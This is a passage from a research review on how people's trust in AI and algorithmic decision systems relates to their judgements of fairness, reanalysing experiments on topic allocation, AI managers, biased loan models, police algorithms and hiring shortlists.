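Both ratings were strongly related to how favourable the students found their topics. Students who were happier with their topic saw the process as fairer on all four of Colquitt's kinds of fairness and trusted the decision-maker more. The Bayes factors were about 10⁴² for overall fairness and 10¹⁹ for trust, but they measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect, so they don't show that favourability was more strongly related to fairness than to trust. The students also rated favourability themselves after the allocation, and those who trusted the process may have been more willing to call an ordinary topic a good one.

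Random assignment removes that problem. In *AI Resource Allocation* (Esch, Werner and colleagues, 2025), 929 adults in Germany tried out a supposed AI that allocated tasks at work, working-time arrangements, allotment gardens and kindergarten places. Participants picked a username, entered their preferences and waited for 40 fictitious participants. The researchers then randomly gave them what they had asked for in two of the four scenarios and something else in the other two.

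Getting the preferred option raised ratings of distributive fairness by 1.44 points, procedural fairness by 0.83 and trust by 0.65, all on 5-point scales. The type of explanation, which ranged from none to a technical description with a diagram of a neural network, had no detectable overall effect on any of these ratings.

All three ratings moved in the same direction, but distributive fairness moved more than twice as far as trust. The 95% intervals, 1.36 to 1.52 and 0.59 to 0.71, are far apart. The wider interval for distributive fairness suggests that those answers varied more between people, perhaps by a third, which would make the gap smaller in standard deviations but account for only part of it. Trust and distributive fairness therefore partly dissociate, even in response to the cue that people cite most often as evidence that the judgements go together. This makes sense because distributive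 fairness is about the outcome, while trust also depends on things that one allocation doesn't reveal.

These participants knew that they were testing a system and wouldn't get a garden. Han, Cui and Yasseri (2026), in *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers*, put a small amount of real money at stake. In their first experiment, 1,157 people played an online puzzle game in groups and tried to identify a robber. An "AI manager" then picked the best player, who received an extra £0.50 on top of a £1.50 fee. The choice was random, so winning carried no information about how the manager judged people, but the winners didn't know that.

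Winners rated the manager as both fairer (η²ₚ = .046, or roughly 0.47 standard deviations) and more trustworthy (η²ₚ = .062, or roughly 0.55 standard deviations). The larger effect on trust could easily be due to chance. By a rough calculation, the difference between the two effects would be significant only if people's trust and fairness ratings correlated at about .8 or more. In a second experiment with 1,348 people, in which the manager had a computer-generated face, winning had the same size of effect on both ratings (η²ₚ = .072, or about 0.59 standard deviations).

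The results may differ from those of the allocation experiment because the questions differed. Esch, Werner and colleagues asked separately about the fairness of the outcome, and answers to that question changed most. A general question about fairness probably mixes outcome and process, so answers to it might be closer to answers about trust.

### The task, and who seems to be deciding

Trust and fairness also tend to move together when people think that a task doesn't suit a machine. *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (Lee, 2018), the best-known study, compared people's reactions to the same managerial decisions when a person or an algorithm had supposedly made them. For mechanical tasks, such as scheduling, people found the algorithm and the person about equally fair and trustworthy. For tasks that seemed to need human judgement, such as hiring, they found the algorithm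 less fair and less trustworthy, partly because they thought it lacked intuition.

In Lee's explanation, one belief about software's ability can lower ratings of both trust and fairness. Software that can't recognise what is good about an unusual applicant will make mistakes, which is a reason not to trust it, and those mistakes will deprive people of jobs they deserve, which is unfair.

Esch, Werner and colleagues found an association in the same direction with a finer measure. They asked participants to place each task on a scale from "entirely human" to "entirely mechanical", because people disagree a lot about which tasks are which. For each standard deviation towards "mechanical", ratings were 0.11 points higher for distributive fairness, 0.09 for procedural fairness and 0.08 for trust. These differences are small compared with the effect of the outcome. Participants also classified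 the tasks themselves, so people who like AI may see more tasks as mechanical.

Studies that change only the name of the decision-maker give less consistent results. *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) found that people rated identical assessments lower on both fairness and trustworthiness when the assessments seemed to come from an algorithm. The students who were allocating topics showed no such difference, perhaps because they saw the allocation as mechanical.

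Choi and Chao found the opposite for fairness in some conditions. Across six experiments with 2,794 people, participants who received an unfavourable decision considered an AI fairer than a human, apparently because they saw it as unemotional, and they reacted less negatively. Choi and Chao argue that people pay more attention to who made a decision when it goes against them. If so, the topic allocation study may have missed the effect because few of its students had much reason to complain. The consequences of fairness that Choi and Chao studied were acceptance of the decision and willingness to stay engaged, which are related to trust but aren't the same thing.

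### Hiring rates and human involvement

Information about how a system treats groups is the cue closest to fairness itself. *Knowing how personnel selection algorithms compare with human recruiters* reports three experiments with 1,382 people. Some participants were told that a selection algorithm led to more women or racial minorities being hired than human recruiters did. They rated the algorithm higher on ability, benevolence and integrity, and were more willing to adopt it and follow its recommendations. Both the ratings and the willingness fell when participants were told that the algorithm reduced the number of women or minorities hired.

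This supports the policy assumption better than the topic allocation study does, perhaps because a specific comparison with recruiters is more convincing than a bare assurance. Perceived ability also rose, even though a hiring rate doesn't show whether the people hired were any good. Participants may have inferred that the algorithm was finding talent that recruiters overlook, or a good impression of its values may have improved their opinion of everything else about it. The paper treats the hiring information as a cue to fairness, but participants may not all have read it that way, since Lima and colleagues found disagreement about favouring marginalised groups.

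Involving a human has a similarly broad effect. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 223 people about a city that uses AI to find illegal holiday rentals. In one version the system was fully automated, while in the other the AI only flagged suspicious rentals and a civil servant made the final decision. Adding the civil servant greatly raised perceived ability, benevolence and integrity, with the version people read accounting for 32%, 18% and 24% of the variation respectively. Even with the civil servant deciding, the average rating for benevolence stayed below the midpoint of the scale.

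The study measured fairness with a single question and didn't measure trust, only beliefs about trustworthiness, namely ability, integrity and benevolence. Together, these three beliefs predicted 71% of the variation in fairness ratings, which is about as much as can be expected for such ratings. With the other beliefs held constant, each extra point of perceived integrity was associated with a fairness rating 0.63 points higher, and each extra point of perceived ability with a rating 0.42 points higher. Perceived benevolence had no significant association with fairness when the other two beliefs were held constant, although it was considerably higher with the civil servant.

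Yurrita and colleagues then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate belief. Having a civil servant decide raised perceived fairness by 1.25 points. In one analysis, 1.40 points passed through perceived ability, and in another, 1.23 passed through perceived integrity. These can't be separate effects, because they add up to more than twice the total. The two ratings probably overlap so much that either analysis captures most of the same effect. The direction of causation is also uncertain. The researchers randomised who made the decision but not what participants believed about ability or integrity, so participants may have rated these higher because they found the process fair.

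### Why joint movement doesn't prove a single judgement

Two ratings can rise together because they measure the same thing, because one causes the other, or because something else, such as a favourable outcome, raises both. Han and colleagues asked for six ratings of the AI manager: fairness, trust, competence, leadership, suitability as a teammate and willingness to work with it. Winning raised all six. Fairness and leadership are different judgements, so the shared rise does not show that fairness and trust are the same judgement. A simpler explanation is that winning £0.50 made people think better of the AI manager in general.

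In the rentals study, agreement with the city's policy on holiday rentals seems to have been another common cause. People who agreed with the policy rated the decision-maker somewhat higher for integrity and the process somewhat higher for fairness, even though their view of the policy doesn't depend on how well or fairly the city enforces it.

Correlations between people have the same weakness. Suppose five applicants rate their trust in a hiring program and its fairness from 1 to 7, then rate both again after learning that it marks down older people.

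| Applicant | Trust before | Trust after | Fairness before | Fairness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| E | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Trust and fairness correlate at .80 both before and after the news, even though the news lowered fairness by one point and left trust unchanged. A correlation depends only on how far each person is from the average, so subtracting a point from everyone's fairness rating doesn't change it.

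The general version is short. Let *G* be a person's overall opinion of the program, *u* and *v* whatever else affects that person's trust and fairness, and *c* equal 1 for people who have seen the cue and 0 for the rest:

$$T = G + u + ac, \qquad F = G + v + bc$$

If *G*, *u* and *v* are unrelated, and *u* and *v* vary equally, the correlation between trust and fairness among people who have all seen the cue (or all not seen it) is

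$$r = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\operatorname{Var}(G) + \operatorname{Var}(u)}$$

The effects of the cue, *a* and *b*, don't appear in this formula, so the correlation would be the same if they were equal or if one of them were zero. Conversely, ratings that are unrelated across people can both rise when everyone gets good news.

A better test of the single-judgement view compares the effects of several cues. If trust and fairness were two measures of one judgement, a cue could change them only by changing that judgement, so the ratio of the change in trust to the change in fairness should be the same for every cue. The allocation and AI manager experiments each provide two cues to compare. Changes in the allocation experiment are in points on a 5-point scale, and changes in the AI manager experiment are rough standardised differences calculated from the published statistics.

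| Study | Cue | Fairness | Trust | Trust ÷ fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esch, Werner and colleagues | Favourable outcome | 0.83 (procedural) | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| | More mechanical task | 0.09 (procedural) | 0.08 | 0.9 |
| | Favourable outcome | 1.44 (distributive) | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| | More mechanical task | 0.11 (distributive) | 0.08 | 0.7 |
| Han and colleagues, text only | Winning | 0.47 | 0.55 | 1.2 |
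| | Manager described as competent (losers only) | 0.21 | 0.20 | 1.0 |

The proportions for procedural fairness and for Han and colleagues' general fairness rating are similar enough to be consistent with trust and fairness being a single judgement. The proportions for distributive fairness look different, but the effects of task type are too small and imprecise to tell whether they differ.

Han and colleagues' second experiment gives little evidence of a separation in the other direction. People who saw the manager's face as feminine trusted it more than people who saw it as masculine (*p* = .016), and there was no significant effect on fairness. But the effect was concentrated among winners, and their *p*-values for trust and fairness were close (.011 and .051).

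In the allocation experiment, whether a task seemed mechanical affected judgements of distributive fairness more when people hadn't got what they wanted, with a Bayes factor of about 4 × 10¹¹ for this interaction. The evidence was against this interaction for trust and procedural fairness. Esch, Werner and colleagues suggest that distributive fairness is a direct reaction to the result, while trust and procedural fairness are steadier assessments of the process.

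They may be right, but the limited scale could have produced some of the interaction. People who got their preferred option rated distributive fairness at about 4.1 out of 5 on average, which left little room for a mechanical task to raise it further, whereas they rated trust at only around 3.4. Bayes factors also depend on which effect sizes the analyst assumes are plausible beforehand. The researchers used their software's default settings, which treat every size of coefficient as equally plausible and so tend to exaggerate evidence that an effect is absent.

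Still, the larger response to the outcome and the interaction both suggest that trust is closer to procedural than to distributive fairness. The interview experiment by Lau and colleagues fits this, since distributive fairness differed there but trust didn't.

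## Does learning that a system is biased lower trust as well as perceived fairness?

Learning that a system is biased usually lowers both trust and perceived fairness. In most experiments that measured both, trust fell roughly half as much as perceived fairness when people learned that a system favoured one group. Some researchers report this smaller drop as no effect on trust, and others as a loss of trust. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how precisely they measured trust and what they asked.

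### A loan model biased against women

In the most detailed experiment, *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024), 350 people in the US predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. For each applicant, participants saw a short profile and the model's prediction, then made their own.

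The profiles came from Prosper, a micro-lending website, but the researchers added a gender or a university to each one so that women were late with repayments more often than men. The model learned this pattern. In the direct version, the profile showed the applicant's gender and the model used it. In the proxy version, the profile showed a university, which stood in for gender, and the model marked down applicants from women's colleges. In every round of ten applicants, the model predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women. That is a parity ratio of 0.67, below the 0.8 threshold in US anti-discrimination guidelines.

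The session ran in this order:

1. Participants rated their trust in AI systems in general.
2. They judged ten applicants. Some also saw an explanation of each prediction, a bar chart of how far each feature had pushed it towards "complete" or "late".
3. They rated how far they agreed that the system was "fair across different genders", and then answered several questions about trust.
4. Everyone learned that the model had failed the 80% rule. In the proxy version, some participants also saw which colleges were associated with women (full disclosure), while the rest read only that systems can discriminate through features such as a zip code.
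5. They judged ten more applicants and answered the same questions again.

This study avoids the timing problem in the mock interviews by Lau and colleagues because it asked about trust and fairness in the same survey. The fairness question came first, so if it made people think about bias, it should have lowered their trust as well. But it asked only about gender, so its answers are closer to a measure of perceived bias than to a general judgement of fairness.

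The table shows the two most important comparisons. Asterisks mark changes with a *p*-value below .0175, the significance threshold Goyal and colleagues used to account for the number of tests.

| Rating, from 1 to 5 | Direct bias: effect of explanations | Proxy bias, with explanations: effect of full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Fair across genders | −0.89* | −0.66* |
| Works well | −0.38* | −0.33* |
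| I am confident in it | −0.23 | −0.33* |
| Better than a person with no training in finance | −0.32 | −0.27* |
| I feel safe relying on it | 0.03 | −0.25* |
| I am wary of it | 0.06 | 0.29* |
| Predictable | 0.14 | −0.12 |

The published figure for "works well" under direct bias is +0.50, which must be a misprint. Goyal and colleagues describe the change as a drop, and their test statistic and other averages both imply about −0.38.

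The group sizes make it doubtful that direct and proxy bias affect trust differently, although trust mostly held when people saw direct bias and fell when they learned about proxy bias. The six groups had 45 to 69 people each, and the comparison for direct bias was between 51 people without explanations and 68 with them. By the formula used for the mock interviews, such a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.52 standard deviations, or roughly half a point on these scales. With the stricter threshold, the difference would have to be nearer 0.6 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. The 95% confidence interval for the change in people's confidence runs from about −0.58 to 0.12, so a fairly large loss of confidence is still possible.

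The comparison for proxy bias was about twice as precise as the one for direct bias because it used people's answers before and after the disclosure. A drop of 0.27 in "better than a person with no training" was therefore significant under proxy bias, while a drop of 0.32 under direct bias was not. The two versions differ more on feelings of safety and wariness, but by a rough calculation those differences could also be due to chance (*p* of about .16 and .25).

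The evidence for a partial dissociation, with trust falling less than fairness, is much stronger here than in the mock interviews. Under direct bias, fairness fell by 0.66 points more than confidence did. A rough test gives a *p*-value of about .008 for that gap even if people's answers to the two questions were unrelated, and a smaller one if they were positively correlated. The equivalent *p*-value for "works well" is about .03. The same test for the mock interviews depended on an unpublished correlation.

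The result under proxy bias is harder to interpret. Every participant received some disclosure, so no group judged ten more applicants and answered again without one. After reading that a model discriminates, people may also rate it as unfair partly to show that they were paying attention, which would exaggerate the drop in perceived fairness. This doesn't affect the comparison for direct bias, where nobody had yet mentioned discrimination.

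Trust didn't always fall less than perceived fairness. Among the 48 people who received full disclosure without explanations, ratings of "works well" fell by 0.41 points and fairness ratings by 0.42, although confidence fell by only 0.21.

Explanations alone did not reveal the proxy bias. Fairness ratings rose by a non-significant 0.11, and people found the model considerably more predictable (up by 0.69). They could see that it gave some colleges a low weight, but apparently didn't realise that these were women's colleges. Some accepted the low weights as correct and wrote that an applicant from a women's college hadn't gone to a good college.

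People who trusted AI more in general also rated the proxy-biased model as fairer. Goyal and colleagues found no consistent effect for direct bias, and conclude that people who trust AI more are worse at noticing hidden bias in particular. But in the first round the two estimates were similar (1.54 for proxy bias and 1.31 for direct bias), and the direct-bias estimate was just less precise.

### What happened to the loan decisions

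Explanations made people's own decisions less fair. When participants saw explanations, the share of women they expected to repay on time was 13 percentage points lower under direct bias and 7 points lower under proxy bias. The share for men didn't change significantly in either case. So under direct bias, participants who saw explanations followed the model more closely in turning down women, even though they rated it as much less fair.

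Goyal and colleagues suggest that an explanation helps people rationalise a biased prediction instead of challenging it. The participants' written comments partly support this. Many people who saw explanations wrote that they were trying to ignore gender, and those who mentioned it tended not to predict that a woman would be late. Others deferred to the model even after the disclosure, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

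Disclosing the bias undid some of the harm. Among people who saw explanations, it raised the share of women they expected to repay by 8 percentage points under direct bias and by 10 percentage points when proxy bias was fully disclosed. People who received both explanations and disclosure rated the model as much less fair than people who received neither, but the two groups' decisions were about equally fair. Participants also had no alternative to the biased model, and people who can choose a fairer one may behave differently.

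Explanations also made participants' predictions slightly more accurate, but the researchers had built the bias into the repayment data, so participants who rated women as less likely to pay on time were more often right. This built-in bias may also be one reason trust held up. Someone who believes that gender really does predict late payment can think it unfair to use gender and still expect the model to predict well.

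### Telling people that a system is fair or unfair

Angerschmid, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explanation in AI-Informed Decision Making*, used a much simpler cue, a statement about whether the system treated men and women with similar profiles alike. They showed 25 university students 18 AI recommendations each, covering health insurance rates and how urgently patients needed treatment. Some recommendations came with a statement that the system treated both sexes alike (high fairness), some with a statement that it didn't, for example because men paid €30 more (low fairness), and some with no statement. After each recommendation, the students answered six questions about trust and one about whether the system treated female and male applicants fairly.

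Angerschmid and colleagues report that the low-fairness statement reduced trust while the high-fairness statement made no difference, and that perceived fairness responded to both. If so, telling people that a system is fair would improve perceived fairness without improving trust. But the evidence for that difference is very weak. Compared with no information, the high-fairness statement had a *p*-value of .023 for perceived fairness and .052 for trust. Neither result meets the researchers' original threshold of .017, which they had set because they were making three comparisons. They then relaxed the threshold to .025, which made the fairness result significant. The two effects are almost the same size, at about 0.26 and 0.23 standard deviations. When the researchers looked at each scenario separately, the high-fairness statement had no significant effect on perceived fairness in either.

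The effect of the low-fairness statement is clearer. It lowered perceived fairness by about 0.63 standard deviations and trust by about 0.38. Both figures are approximate, because they treat the 450 ratings as if they came from 450 people rather than 25 students, and 25 is a small sample. The fairness question nearly repeats the statement. A student who has just read that men pay more will probably disagree that the system treats both genders fairly, whatever else they think of it.

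The weak response to good news fits the topic allocation experiment, where an assurance of fairness also had little effect.

### A police decision that succeeded or failed

The police study, *Artificial fairness?* (Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues, 2021), is a useful comparison because its participants did not learn of any bias. In it, 642 UK residents read about one of two decisions: a sergeant stopping and searching some suspicious men, or an inspector sending extra officers to a crime hotspot. The officer relied on either experience or an algorithm, and the decision either succeeded (the search turned up items for committing a crime, or crime in the area fell by 16%) or failed. Participants then answered six questions about how trustworthy the decision was, such as whether it was effective and appropriate, and three about how fair and impartial it was. The questions were about the officer,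 even when the officer had relied on an algorithm.

Success raised both ratings. For fairness, however, the published averages can't be right. Hobson and colleagues give them as 1.07 after a success and −1.07 after a failure, with a standard deviation of about 0.76. That would be a gap of 2.8 standard deviations, which is enormous. With two groups of equal size, the *F* statistic (which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them) is roughly

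$$F \approx \frac{N}{4}\,d^2 = \frac{642}{4} \times 2.8^2 \approx 1{,}260$$

The reported *F* is 12.78. The averages for the separate experimental groups imply 0.107 and −0.107, which fit that *F* well, so somebody misplaced a decimal point. The corrected effect of success on fairness was about 0.28 standard deviations. The effect on trustworthiness was about 0.57, twice as large, and the difference is unlikely to be chance.

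The type of decision affected ratings of both trustworthiness and fairness, but the effects on fairness cancelled out on average. Overall, people rated the stop and search as more trustworthy than the hotspot decision (*F* = 13.07) and about equally fair (*F* = 0.002). When an officer's experience guided the decision, people rated the hotspot decision as fairer than the stop and search by 0.18 and more trustworthy by 0.07. When an algorithm guided it, they rated the hotspot decision as less fair by 0.18 and less trustworthy by 0.51. The separation between trust and perceived fairness is again one of degree, because the algorithm's use in the hotspot scenario lowered trust a lot and perceived fairness only a little.

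Overall, using an algorithm lowered trustworthiness by about 0.37 standard deviations and had no significant effect on fairness (*p* = .24), although the paper's abstract describes algorithmic decisions as less fair too. Hobson and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that people accepted the algorithm in the stop and search because they already suspected officers of bias there.

The cues in this study therefore affected trust more than perceived fairness, the reverse of the loan study's result. That makes sense if trust questions are largely about whether a decision works and fairness questions about how it treats people.

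### Studies in which trust clearly fell

*Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support* (Kares, König and colleagues, 2023) reports a significant loss of trust in two experiments. Participants, most of them psychology students, played managers who received a list of 12 people chosen from a larger pool. The people listed were job applicants in the first experiment (170 participants) and employees who might receive a bonus in the second (154 participants). The list came from a colleague, an automated system or both together. It contained either six men and six women or mostly men, apparently ten men and two women. (The paper gives "10 men and 10 women", which is impossible in a list of 12.) The researchers didn't tell participants that the lopsided list was biased, but in the first experiment nearly everyone who saw it noticed the imbalance.

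On 5-point scales, the mostly male list lowered fairness ratings by about 0.6 points in the first experiment and 0.8 in the second. It lowered trust by about 0.3 and 0.4. Kares and colleagues found no sign that the loss depended on whether the list came from a person or a machine.

These results are usually read, correctly, as evidence that unfairness damages trust. They are also evidence that trust falls less than perceived fairness does. Most of this research doesn't test the difference between the two effects, but Kares and colleagues published the correlation between people's trust and fairness ratings (.42 in the first experiment and .50 in the second), which makes the test possible. The difference has a *p*-value of about .1 in the first experiment, about .02 in the second, and about .005 when the two are combined.

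People trusted a fully automated list less than the others (the correlations with trust were −.32 and −.27) but considered it just as fair (.08 and .01). The mostly male list, by contrast, lowered trust about half as much as it lowered perceived fairness. If trust and fairness were a single judgement, the ratio between the two effects should have been the same in both cases. One weakness in this argument is that the fairness question was about the list, while the trust questions were about whoever had made it. A manager might well call one list unfair, attribute it to bad luck, and still trust whoever made it.

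The imbalance probably affected behaviour too. Across all three sources, participants rejected about 45% of the mostly male lists and 31% of the balanced ones in the first experiment, and 38% and 12% in the second. Kares and colleagues report no significant effect, but their figure covers only lists from the human colleague. The difference across all lists in the second experiment is far too large to be due to chance.

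In Lima and colleagues' study of fair, affirmative and discriminatory algorithms, trust fell almost as far as perceived fairness. Participants rated both from 0 to 6. In the hiring experiment, people who read that the algorithm favoured historically privileged groups rated its fairness 1.44 points lower and their trust in it 1.24 points lower than people who read nothing about how it treated groups. These drops were about 0.89 and 0.81 standard deviations.

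The wording of the trust question probably matters. Lima and colleagues asked how much people trusted the algorithm to make "good-quality recommendations". An algorithm that passes over equally qualified applicants because of their group makes poor recommendations as well as unfair ones, so people had a reason to rate it lower on both trust and fairness.

An algorithm that favoured marginalised groups produced a different pattern. Participants rated it 0.55 points lower on fairness than the algorithm with no information about bias, a significant drop, and 0.23 points lower on trust, which wasn't significant. Some may have thought that favouring these groups corrected for past discrimination and so led to better choices, even if it was unfair to other applicants. But the difference between the two drops would be significant only if trust and fairness ratings correlated at about .7 or more.

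Biased answers from a chatbot also reduce trust. *Prejudiced interactions with large language models (LLMs) reduce trustworthiness and behavioral intentions* (Petzel and Sowerby, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with Black Americans and women. Participants viewed ChatGPT conversations that were either unbiased or contained racial or gender disparities in salary, and they rated language models as more trustworthy after the unbiased ones. The experiments show that bias affects the trust of people in the groups it disadvantages, but they don't show whether perceived fairness would have changed more.

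### How far trust falls compared with fairness

The table lists the results that allow a comparison. Changes are in points on each study's own scale, except in the last row, where they are in standard deviations. For the loan study, trust is the rating of confidence in the system.

| Study | How people learned of the bias | Fairness | Trust | Trust ÷ fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | Explanations that showed the influence of gender | −0.89 | −0.23 | 0.3 |
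| | Full disclosure of proxy bias, with explanations | −0.66 | −0.33 | 0.5 |
| | Full disclosure of proxy bias, without explanations | −0.42 | −0.21 | 0.5 |
| Kares and colleagues | Mostly male list of applicants | −0.58 | −0.32 | 0.6 |
| | Mostly male list for bonuses | −0.84 | −0.43 | 0.5 |
| Lima and colleagues | Description of an algorithm favouring marginalised groups | −0.55 | −0.23 | 0.4 |
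| | Description of an algorithm favouring privileged groups | −1.44 | −1.24 | 0.9 |
| Angerschmid and colleagues | Statement that the system treated men and women differently | −0.63 | −0.38 | 0.6 |

Trust fell in every row, but always by less than fairness. Not all of these drops in trust are significant on their own, and the ratios are imprecise. If "works well" replaced confidence in the loan study, its three ratios would be 0.4, 0.5 and 1.0. Still, although the studies seemed to disagree about whether trust falls at all, most of the results are consistent with trust falling about half as much as fairness. The clear exception is the algorithm that favoured privileged groups.

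### Why trust might fall further in some cases

People can only react to bias that they notice. In the loan study, explanations lowered fairness ratings when the profile showed gender but not when it showed a university. Ratings for the university version fell once people learned what the model was doing. Visibility therefore explains when perceived fairness falls, but not why trust falls less. People who saw gender in the profile could see the bias, and their confidence in the model still fell only slightly, if at all.

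It is also plausible that people lose more trust when the bias is against their own group, but the evidence so far is weak and mostly negative. Goyal and colleagues found almost no correlation between being a man and rating the model as fair (.045, *p* = .40), although the model was biased against women. An exploratory analysis in the first experiment by Kares and colleagues found no effect of participants' gender on trust. Lima and colleagues found that people of different races and genders had similar views of the discriminatory algorithm, but the study named no groups, so participants couldn't know whether the algorithm would have harmed them. The experiments by Petzel and Sowerby show that members of disadvantaged groups lose trust, but not that they lose more than other people would.

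The closest thing to positive evidence comes from the bail experiment by Lima and colleagues, where ratings of the algorithm that favoured marginalised groups split by race, for trust as well as fairness. Most participants thought of racial minorities when asked who was marginalised, so many of those who weren't white may have pictured an algorithm that helped people like them. If so, group interest changed both ratings together.

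The participants in these experiments played loan officers and managers or read about strangers, so none of them had a personal stake in the decisions. A woman whose own loan application the model had rejected might react quite differently, but none of the experiments tested this.

The best explanation is that trust falls when people take bias as a sign of poor performance. The 57-year-old applicant has reason to call the screening program unfair but little reason to doubt its competence. She would have reason to doubt that too if she learned that it had turned away excellent candidates because of their age. This would explain why trust fell so far when Lima and colleagues asked about the quality of recommendations, and why "works well" was the only trust rating to fall significantly when people saw direct bias in the loan model. It also fits the police study, where success raised trustworthiness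 twice as much as fairness.

But this is still conjecture, because none of these studies varied bias and accuracy independently. Hobson and colleagues varied the model's success without mentioning bias, and Goyal and colleagues varied the signs of bias without varying what people knew about the model's accuracy. A version of the loan experiment could vary both by telling half the participants that the women whom the model marked down had repaid as reliably as the men, and the other half that those women had repaid late more often. Both groups would know that the model used gender. If the performance explanation is right, trust should fall much further in the first group, while fairness ratings should fall in both.

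## Why do some people see a system as unbiased and still not trust it?

People tend to think software is less prejudiced than a person but worse at judging people, and their trust depends more on its competence than on its impartiality. Some also object to software making decisions about people at all. Managers could believe that their employer's screening program is unbiased and still be unwilling to rely on it. The loan study by Goyal and colleagues found roughly the reverse, with people rating a model as unfair to women but losing little confidence in it.

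### Twelve shortlists and an apology

The main evidence comes from Langer and colleagues, who asked 121 people to imagine hiring trainees for an insurance company. In each of twelve rounds, participants received a shortlist of six to eight applicants, supposedly from either a colleague or an automated system. They saw each applicant's portrait and details such as age, work experience and school grade. The company's stated goals were customer satisfaction, innovation and diversity.

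In rounds five to eight, most of the applicants on the lists were men. Before round nine, participants read an apology saying that the applicant pool had contained about as many women as men and that the problem no longer existed. In every round, participants rated the fairness of the list and their trust in its source, then accepted or rejected the list. In six of the rounds, they also rated the source's ability, integrity and benevolence.

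The integrity questions were only about whether the source's decisions were unbiased and objective, so integrity here means little more than a lack of bias.

The system started with lower trust and lower perceived ability than the colleague, but higher perceived integrity. Averages for each group over the whole experiment follow approximately from the published correlations and standard deviations:

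| Rating, from 1 to 7 | Colleague | Automated system |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Integrity | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Trust | 4.1 | 3.3 |

The midpoint of the scale is 4, so on average participants thought the system was somewhat unbiased and the colleague somewhat biased. Ratings of mostly male lists lowered these averages. The trust averages cover all four of those lists, while the other averages cover two.

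Based on research on alarms and other monitoring systems, Langer and colleagues predicted that the biased lists would damage the system's ratings more than the human colleague's, because people expect machines to be nearly perfect. Instead, trust, perceived ability and perceived integrity all fell further for the colleague (η²ₚ of .11, .14 and .07 for the differences).

The system's integrity rating started higher than the colleague's and still fell less. Their overall trustworthiness scores started almost level, and the colleague's fell below the system's. So the difference could be partly, but probably not entirely, because the system had less trust to lose.

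After the apology, the human colleague regained more trust than the system did. Langer et al. suggest that people expect a human to learn from a mistake, although the colleague also had more trust to regain. The apology was also vague, so participants could imagine that the colleague had received training or that a developer had corrected the software.

Participants accepted the lists at similar rates whether the colleague or the system had made them. Acceptance fell from 73% to 27% for the colleague's lists and from 69% to 28% for the system's, then returned to its original level in both cases. Participants could see the applicants, so they may have been judging the list more than its source.

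Most participants were psychology students, and Langer and colleagues excluded 90 of the original 211 people. Of those 90, 44 misremembered whether they had read a warning that the source could make errors, and 30 misremembered whether the source was a person or a machine. Whether the source was a person or a machine probably mattered least to the people who forgot it, so excluding them could exaggerate the difference between the colleague and the system. But the main results held when the researchers put most of the excluded people back, bringing the sample to 198. A finding that the warning made people react more strongly to the system's bias and to the apology mostly disappeared.

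A bigger problem is that diversity was one of the company's goals. A mostly male list therefore failed at the assigned task and may also have been unfair, so participants had reason to doubt the competence of whoever produced it. The study can't show how much trust they would have lost over unfairness alone.

Kares and colleagues ran similar experiments and also found less trust in an automated list, but no evidence that bias reduced trust in the human more than in the machine. The lower trust in the system therefore seems fairly well established, but the milder reaction to its bias is less certain.

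### How much trust depends on ability and integrity

Across the whole sample, trust correlated at .70 with perceived ability and at only .17 with perceived integrity. The second figure makes participants seem less concerned about bias than they were, because combining people who judged the system with people who judged the colleague hides much of the link between integrity and trust within each group. The first group tended to give high integrity ratings and low trust ratings, while the second did the reverse.

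A partial correlation removes this distortion by holding a third variable constant. Let *x* be the belief (ability or integrity), *y* trust, and *z* the type of decision-maker, with 0 for the colleague and 1 for the system:

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}$$

The calculation needs three more published correlations. The type of decision-maker correlates at −.34 with ability, .43 with integrity and −.41 with trust, where a negative number means lower ratings for the system. For ability and trust, the result is

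$$\frac{.70 - (-.34)(-.41)}{\sqrt{(1 - .34^2)(1 - .41^2)}} = \frac{.561}{.858} \approx .65$$

and for integrity and trust it is

$$\frac{.17 - (.43)(-.41)}{\sqrt{(1 - .43^2)(1 - .41^2)}} = \frac{.346}{.823} \approx .42$$

The link with integrity was much stronger than it first appeared, but still weaker than the link with ability. By a rough test, the gap between .65 and .42 is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* of about .003).

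Ability and integrity ratings also overlap, so each one's correlation with trust falls when the other is held constant, to about .58 for ability and .21 for integrity. Among people who thought a source equally able, those who thought it less biased still trusted it somewhat more.

The same correlations give a rough idea of why participants trusted the system less, by about 0.80 points. In a regression, the system's lower ability rating accounts for about 0.37 points of this gap, and its higher integrity rating offsets about 0.15. That leaves 0.58 points that neither belief explains. Doubts about ability therefore seem to be an important part of the reason, but not all of it.

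These are correlations between people's average ratings, so they don't show that ability or integrity caused trust. The calculations also assume that each belief is linked to trust as strongly for the system as for the colleague. The wording of the questions may also inflate ability's correlation with trust, since one of the two trust items was about whether people would strongly rely on the source.

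### Do people think machines can be prejudiced?

Jago and Laurin (2022), in *Assumptions About Algorithms' Capacity for Discrimination*, conclude from seven studies that people assume algorithms discriminate less than humans do. They attribute this assumption to a belief that algorithms are more accurate and less emotional.

The belief in accuracy may be compatible with the low ability ratings in the shortlist experiment, because one of the ability questions there was whether the system could consider all the important information. Someone might think that a program measures typing speed perfectly but that typing speed is a poor guide to who will make a good trainee.

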